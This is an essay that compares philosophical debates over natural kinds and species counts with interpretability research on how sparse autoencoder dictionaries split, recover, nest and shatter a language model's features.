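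Unlike a pheneticist's clusters, Boyd's kinds require a mechanism behind the clustering. In the earlier example, recipes on the web nearly always follow a family anecdote because of the habits of the people who write them. For a language model, recipes and anecdotes would form a kind only if something in its weights made it process the two alike. The philosopher Matthew Slater prefers to drop the mechanism and require only that the cluster be stable enough to support predictions, a standard the recipe-and-anecdote group might meet. Carl Craver, another critic, objects that people decide by convention where one mechanism ends and the next begins. Researchers have the same difficulty deciding what counts as one circuit in a network.

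John Dupré denies that there must be a single best division. Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, quotes his thesis that there are "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways of classifying objects in the world", which may cut across one another. In one of his examples, botanists traditionally put onions and garlic in the lily family, though florists would not call them lilies, and florists sell calla lilies, which botanists put in a different family. Both groupings reflect real similarities. Dupré still calls himself a realist because these similarities exist whether or not anyone is interested in them, but he denies that kinds must form a hierarchy or have sharp boundaries.

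These views lead to different expectations about a neural network. Suppose one part of a model responds to anything blue, while another responds only to blue squares. Dupré could accept "blue" and "blue square" as equally real categories of that model. He would have no reason to accept "blue square" if nothing in the model responded to the combination.

### Species as a test case

Species were long the standard example of natural kinds, but biologists disagree about how many species there are, even when they accept the same data. Those who prefer a few broad species are called lumpers, and those who prefer many narrow ones are called splitters. Most biologists long counted giraffes as one species with about nine subspecies. Recent studies have proposed three, four or eight species, and in 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature adopted four.

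Mill's criterion doesn't settle how many categories there should be, because both broad and narrow groups meet it. Giraffes have endlessly many properties in common, but so do Masai giraffes and hoofed mammals in general.

Boyd's account does better because it points to a mechanism. In animals that reproduce sexually, interbreeding spreads genes through a population and helps keep its members alike. Different types of giraffe can interbreed in captivity but seldom do in the wild, so interbreeding joins them only weakly. Boyd expects such borderline cases because new species form through intermediate populations, and a definition that assigned every animal to exactly one species would hide how species arise.

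Dupré (1999) draws a stronger conclusion from the same gradations, which is that different schemes can suit different purposes. If organisms came in sharply separate kinds, he thinks, identifying those kinds would be the obvious aim of taxonomy, but they don't. In *Promiscuous Realism* (1996), a reply to Wilson, Dupré granted that biologists might yet converge on one concept of species, but he thought the evidence was against it.

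One statistical method seems to offer a way out. The multispecies coalescent uses the family trees of many genes to find groups of animals that have stopped exchanging genes. A population of N animals carries 2N copies of each gene, so two copies have a probability of 1/(2N) of descending from the same copy one generation earlier. If the population has been isolated for t generations, the probability that two of its copies have a common ancestor more recent than the split is about

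P = 1 − e^(−t/2N)

Two copies from different populations can't have an ancestor that recent. With 10,000 animals and 500 generations of isolation, P is about 2.5%. A biologist who compared 20 genes would probably miss such a small difference, but with 2,000 genes, about 50 would show it.

More data therefore reveals more recent splits, but most splits between populations never lead to new species. In 2017 Jeet Sukumaran and Lacey Knowles simulated evolution in which populations often separated but only some became species. The method tended to report the separate populations as species. Sukumaran and Knowles concluded that it detects genetic structure but cannot identify which parts of that structure are species boundaries.

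In the same year, Nathan Jackson and colleagues suggested recognising one species when P is below 0.2 and two when it is above 0.7, and calling cases in between ambiguous. For populations of 10,000, those limits correspond to about 4,500 and 24,000 generations. The rule is sensible, but the limits are rules of thumb, because genetic data can be used to measure how separate two populations are but not to decide how much separation makes a species.

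### What a larger dictionary adds

Larger dictionaries also make finer divisions. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, this latent split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. Interpretability researchers call this feature splitting. If a model has a definite set of features, researchers would like to know at what dictionary size the splitting should stop.

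Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that no dictionary size gives the correct division. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit divides into smaller ones. They tested completeness with SAE stitching, moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error.

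Suppose the activation contains one unit of a certain direction, and the small SAE already supplies 0.9 of it. The squared error is 0.01. If we add a latent from the larger SAE that supplies another 0.9 of the same direction, the total is 1.8 and the error rises to 0.64. Adding a latent for something the small SAE had missed would lower the error. The researchers call latents that lower the error "novel" and the duplicates "reconstruction latents".

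Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used the direction of each latent as a shortcut. For GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 were novel compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent fired, the smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

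Leask and colleagues then moved from 768 latents to 12,288 in steps, each time adding the novel latents and replacing groups of old latents with their counterparts. Both operations lowered the average error. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and their latents were not merely coarse versions of the later ones.

To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each of 49,152 latent directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, space and words that start with a capital E. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

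The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. That is far above chance, because four of 2,304 random directions would typically account for less than a tenth of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But some of the remaining 45% may be error, and some may be specific to Einstein. The multiple-choice test was also fairly easy, since the four wrong answers were random latents, few of which would concern German scientists.

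Even if a meta-SAE can divide a concept's direction into parts, the model may not assemble the concept from those parts. A model might store "Einstein" as a single unit whose direction lies near those of other scientists because later layers treat them similarly. A meta-SAE would divide that direction too, but the division would describe how Einstein resembles other people.

The meta-SAE's units closely resembled latents in an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. Leask and colleagues conclude that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents from smaller ones, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square". They don't claim that canonical units are impossible, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They advise trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

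### The case for atomic features

An opposing view appeared the following year. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. They suppose that for every text x, the model's vector is

f(x) = A z(x)

A contains M fixed directions of length 1, and z(x) lists the strengths of M features. No strength is negative, and at most K are above zero for any one text. The directions must also be distinct enough that

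‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ between 0 and 1 and every list v with at most 2K entries that aren't zero. If two different lists of features gave the same vector, their difference would be a list of this kind with Av = 0, which the condition forbids. So the vector always determines which features are present.

From this postulate, Peng and colleagues proved that no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity reproduces every vector exactly, except one that lists the same features in a different order. They also proved that no dictionary of any size can do so with fewer than K active features, and that a dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K active features for some texts. Earlier theorems had compared only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity.

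The proof needs a condition called richness. For every set of K features, there must be texts in which their strengths vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional spaces contains all the combinations. With K = 2, this means the paired strengths of "blue" and "square" can't all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin. If every blue square had both features at strength 1, the pairs would all lie on one line, so the theorem wouldn't apply, and a single "blue square" latent could rebuild them perfectly. If shades of blue and degrees of squareness vary independently, the pairs fill part of a plane, and no finite set of latents, used one at a time, can rebuild every point exactly.

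Richness is hard for language to meet because it requires every possible set of K features to occur together, including sets that no writer has combined. Hierarchies also violate it, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

Real SAEs are also inexact and probably much smaller than M. A further theorem, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries of this kind. It concerns a dictionary with m directions, where m is less than M, that may use K of them at a time and has an error within a fixed factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary approximately recovers every feature i for which

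pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features after the m most common, and C is a constant. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other, and the strengths must again vary freely. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more features are recovered, starting with the most common.

In Peng and colleagues' analogy, someone who sees the same tree beside the same sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree in a forest, they would need another word that means "no sidewalk", so they would do better to learn the ordinary words "tree" and "sidewalk".

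If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², and C is 1, the theorem guarantees recovery of only about 64 features in a dictionary of 4,096. In the researchers' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

### Three predictions and their tests

The theory leads to three predictions:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
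- Large enough dictionaries should contain both general features and their special cases.

Under the third prediction, a general latent that splits as the dictionary grows should eventually reappear. A separate theorem for hierarchies supports this, but it guarantees only that latents fire in the right places, not that they have the right directions.

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines can compare with the vectors of other texts. They trained TopK SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 90 million texts. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. When latents were matched by which texts they fired on,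 the figures were 60% and 66%.

For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets built from other sources. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%. This is good evidence that SAEs are less sensitive than PCA to the choice of text. Dictionaries for an untrained embedding model would be a stricter comparison, because they would show how much agreement comes from regularities that all English text contains.

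The third test used letter prefixes, places, and species from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a public database. On average, latents matched every level of these hierarchies best in the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For each two-letter beginning, the table shows the share of words on which the Gemini latent for words starting with "a" fired.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
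|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general latent broke up and then returned, as the theory predicts. But the two largest dictionaries were also the only ones that could use 128 latents at a time, compared with 32 in the smallest. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They accept that the splitting may have come mainly from limiting active latents too strictly. This explanation agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on L0, but it makes the return of the "a" latent weaker evidence that dictionary size has an effect.

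The same latent also shows a limit of matching by direction. In the dictionary of 2,048, its direction is almost identical to that of the "a" latent in the largest dictionary, so the two would easily count as a match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet it missed three-quarters of the "ab" words. The figures based on where latents fire therefore better indicate whether a category has survived.

### Whether the two studies contradict each other

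Peng et al. and Leask et al. agree on more than their titles suggest. Leask et al. found that larger dictionaries contain information that smaller ones lack, which the recovery principle predicts because larger dictionaries can recover rarer features. The incompleteness of a dictionary at one size is a reason not to use it as a full list of features, but it is not evidence that no such list exists.

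The two studies disagree about which latents are combinations. In the meta-SAE experiment, latents from the large dictionary were mixtures of units like those in a small one. Peng and colleagues instead describe latents in small dictionaries as "molecules" made of atoms from the large one. For example, a Gemini latent in the 4,096-latent dictionary fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They could write its direction as a mixture of latents from the 131,072-latent dictionary, which mostly separated these subjects.

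Both descriptions can be right about their own examples. A small dictionary has too few latents and may merge unrelated subjects. In a large dictionary, a limit on how many latents can be active at once favours learning combinations. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 768 latents to 98,304, but the average number active rose only from 35 to 44. In their toy case with three colours and three shapes, the correct dictionary has six latents, two of them active at a time, while a dictionary of combinations such as "blue square" has nine, with one active. Peng and colleagues' theorem rules out an exact dictionary of combinations if the strengths of the features vary freely. Their recovery principle assumes that the SAE may use as many latents as there are features present.

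Researchers could test the atomic theory by retraining the large GPT-2 dictionaries with more latents active. If the theory is right, "Einstein" should then divide less neatly. If a meta-SAE still explained half the variance, strict sparsity couldn't be the whole reason that latents divide.

The persistence results don't show whether the latents are atoms. A "blue square" latent could reappear in every larger dictionary, just as it could with every random seed. Peng and colleagues use latents from their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, but a dictionary of a million latents might split those latents further.

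The models also differ. Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream, which later layers use. An embedding is the end of the computation, so Peng and colleagues' tests can't show whether a later layer relies on the features they found. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next. Until someone does, the results are encouraging for dictionaries of embeddings but are little evidence about the features inside a chatbot.

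### Do the categories form a hierarchy?

Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of general and specific latents in their largest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Such chains suggest that there may be no single correct level of detail, because broad and narrow categories can coexist. But convincing examples don't show how well the latents behave as a hierarchy.

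*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a meaningful hierarchy would require. If a "tennis racket" latent fires, the "tennis" latent should fire too, usually at least as strongly. The general latent should respond to a wider range of images than the specific one. Latents that share a parent should also resemble one another. The researchers allowed a latent to have several parents, so they didn't impose the philosophers' rule against partial overlap.

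They trained six kinds of SAE on three image encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and the one in Gemma 4 E2B, and linked latents according to how often one fired when the other did. Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. An ordinary TopK SAE for CLIP had 2,120 latents in its hierarchy, about 80 of them at the third level or below. A Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active latents, instead of the dictionary size, had 1,147 of 3,341 latents at those levels.

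Even when both latents fired, the stronger the specific latent was, the weaker the general one tended to be. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, since the general latent weakens without switching off. Using its strength to measure how much tennis an image contains would give misleading answers on the clearest cases.

Building a hierarchy into the SAE didn't solve the problem. One design lets each specific latent fire only when its assigned parent fires, so it always meets the rule about firing together. But the supposedly specific latents were hardly ever more specific than their parents.

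The hierarchies may also be shallow because the image dictionaries were small. They had roughly 6,000 latents, about a twentieth as many as Peng and colleagues' largest. The two studies don't show whether images are less hierarchical than text or whether the image dictionaries were too small.

One of the unexpected groups in the image hierarchies was a "pool" latent for CLIP, which covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, so the word "pool" is a basis for grouping them. A person sorting photographs by appearance would separate the billiards tables from the water. Dupré's view fits this case well, because both groupings have a basis. But only the grouping by word seems to explain how CLIP arranges its vectors, and the study didn't test whether anything in CLIP uses that grouping.

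### Categories without joints

Both sides of the dispute over atoms assume that there are separate things to count, but some subjects vary continuously. Temperature runs from cold to hot with no natural break, and hues run from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for temperature, age, colour and dates follow smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds.

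Suppose the activations for hues form a circle of radius 1. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can rebuild every point on it exactly, with at most two active at a time. The researchers call this "capture", because a small fixed group of latents covers the whole shape.

An SAE can also give each stretch of the circle its own latent, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. With seven evenly spaced latents and only one active, the squared error is never more than sin²(180°/7), or about 0.19. With 28 latents, the limit falls to about 0.01. Each additional latent improves the fit a little, so the error can't be used to identify a natural number of hues. Rotating all seven latents by the same angle leaves the largest error unchanged, so two SAEs could divide the circle at different places and be equally accurate. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the disagreement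 between SAEs trained with different random seeds.

They tested these possibilities on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Each activation combined four of the shapes. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents were active. When many more were active, the SAEs showed an intermediate pattern called dilution, in which many latents cover overlapping parts of a shape and no small group covers all of it.

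The researchers also found dilution in Llama. They trained five types of SAE, chose latents one at a time to rebuild each shape, and needed many more latents than the number of dimensions the shape occupies. In the shape for years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others responded to the decade. Goodfire, the company behind the work, gives an example from temperature in its summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One latent, labeled "Cold weather and its effects", fires at one end of the curve, while another covers extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but neither indicates that the model places cold and heat on a single scale.

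Bhalla and colleagues recovered the whole shape by grouping latents that fire together more or less often than expected from their individual rates. This recovered the scale for temperature and the surface for colour, and found a new structure for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' directions worked less well, because latents for opposite ends of a curve may point in different directions. The researchers compared the methods on only three known shapes, with three latents each, and they call their procedure a workaround until better tools exist.

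Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. If a few features rise and fall together in a regular way, their sum traces a curve even though each feature is a straight direction. In their embeddings, small sets of latents reproduced the curves for dates and colours. On this account, hue might be the combined effect of a few overlapping colour features.

Bhalla and colleagues' strongest evidence that the model uses the curves comes from steering. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This shows that the arrangement affects the output, but it doesn't decide between curves and atoms, because lowering a "Wednesday" feature while raising a "Thursday" one would also produce a gradual change. Values that are far apart, such as cold and hot, make a better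 test because the straight path between them leaves the curve. If the model's answers passed through "mild" along the curve but became confused along the straight path, the curve would be the better description of what the model uses.

A continuous scale can be a natural category as a whole, but it has no correct number of parts. On Boyd's account, species have vague boundaries because populations separate gradually, yet sparrows and giraffes are clearly distinct. Temperatures, however far apart, belong to one ordered scale, and a dictionary that lists "cold" and "hot" as unrelated entries leaves out that order.

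### When the number of groups may not matter

Some biologists have stopped arguing about the number of groups. In *The Troubled Growth of Statistical Phylogenetics*, Felsenstein (2001) called how taxonomists use evolutionary trees "nearly irrelevant". For example, a vet who knows when giraffe populations separated and how often they interbreed can predict which ones are likely to share a genetic disease, and classifying them as one species or four adds nothing to the prediction.

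The number of species biologists recognize still has practical effects, because conservation laws often protect named species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that how biologists choose the units can affect the evolutionary tree itself. A biologist has to decide what to put at the tips of the branches before working out how the branches join. If the tips are populations that still exchange genes, a branching tree may be the wrong kind of diagram.

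Researchers who judge interpretability by tasks alone take a similar attitude to dictionaries, and Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a dictionary's size by trial comes close to it. The advice is sound for someone who wants to remove one known topic from a model's output, because a dictionary that does this reliably is good enough whether or not its latents are atoms. It helps less with an audit for unknown problems, because nobody yet has a task on which to compare sizes.

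The comparison with Felsenstein is also imperfect, because he could set classification aside and still have the tree, which consists of claims about history that can turn out to be false. A score on a task includes no such claims. The nearest equivalent in a network would be an account of which internal changes alter which outputs. If two dictionaries of different sizes predicted the same effects for every change, choosing between them would be like choosing the number of giraffe species. But their predictions will often differ. For example, if a dictionary has separate "blue" and "square" latents, weakening "blue" should not change the model's answers about shape, and an experiment can test this.
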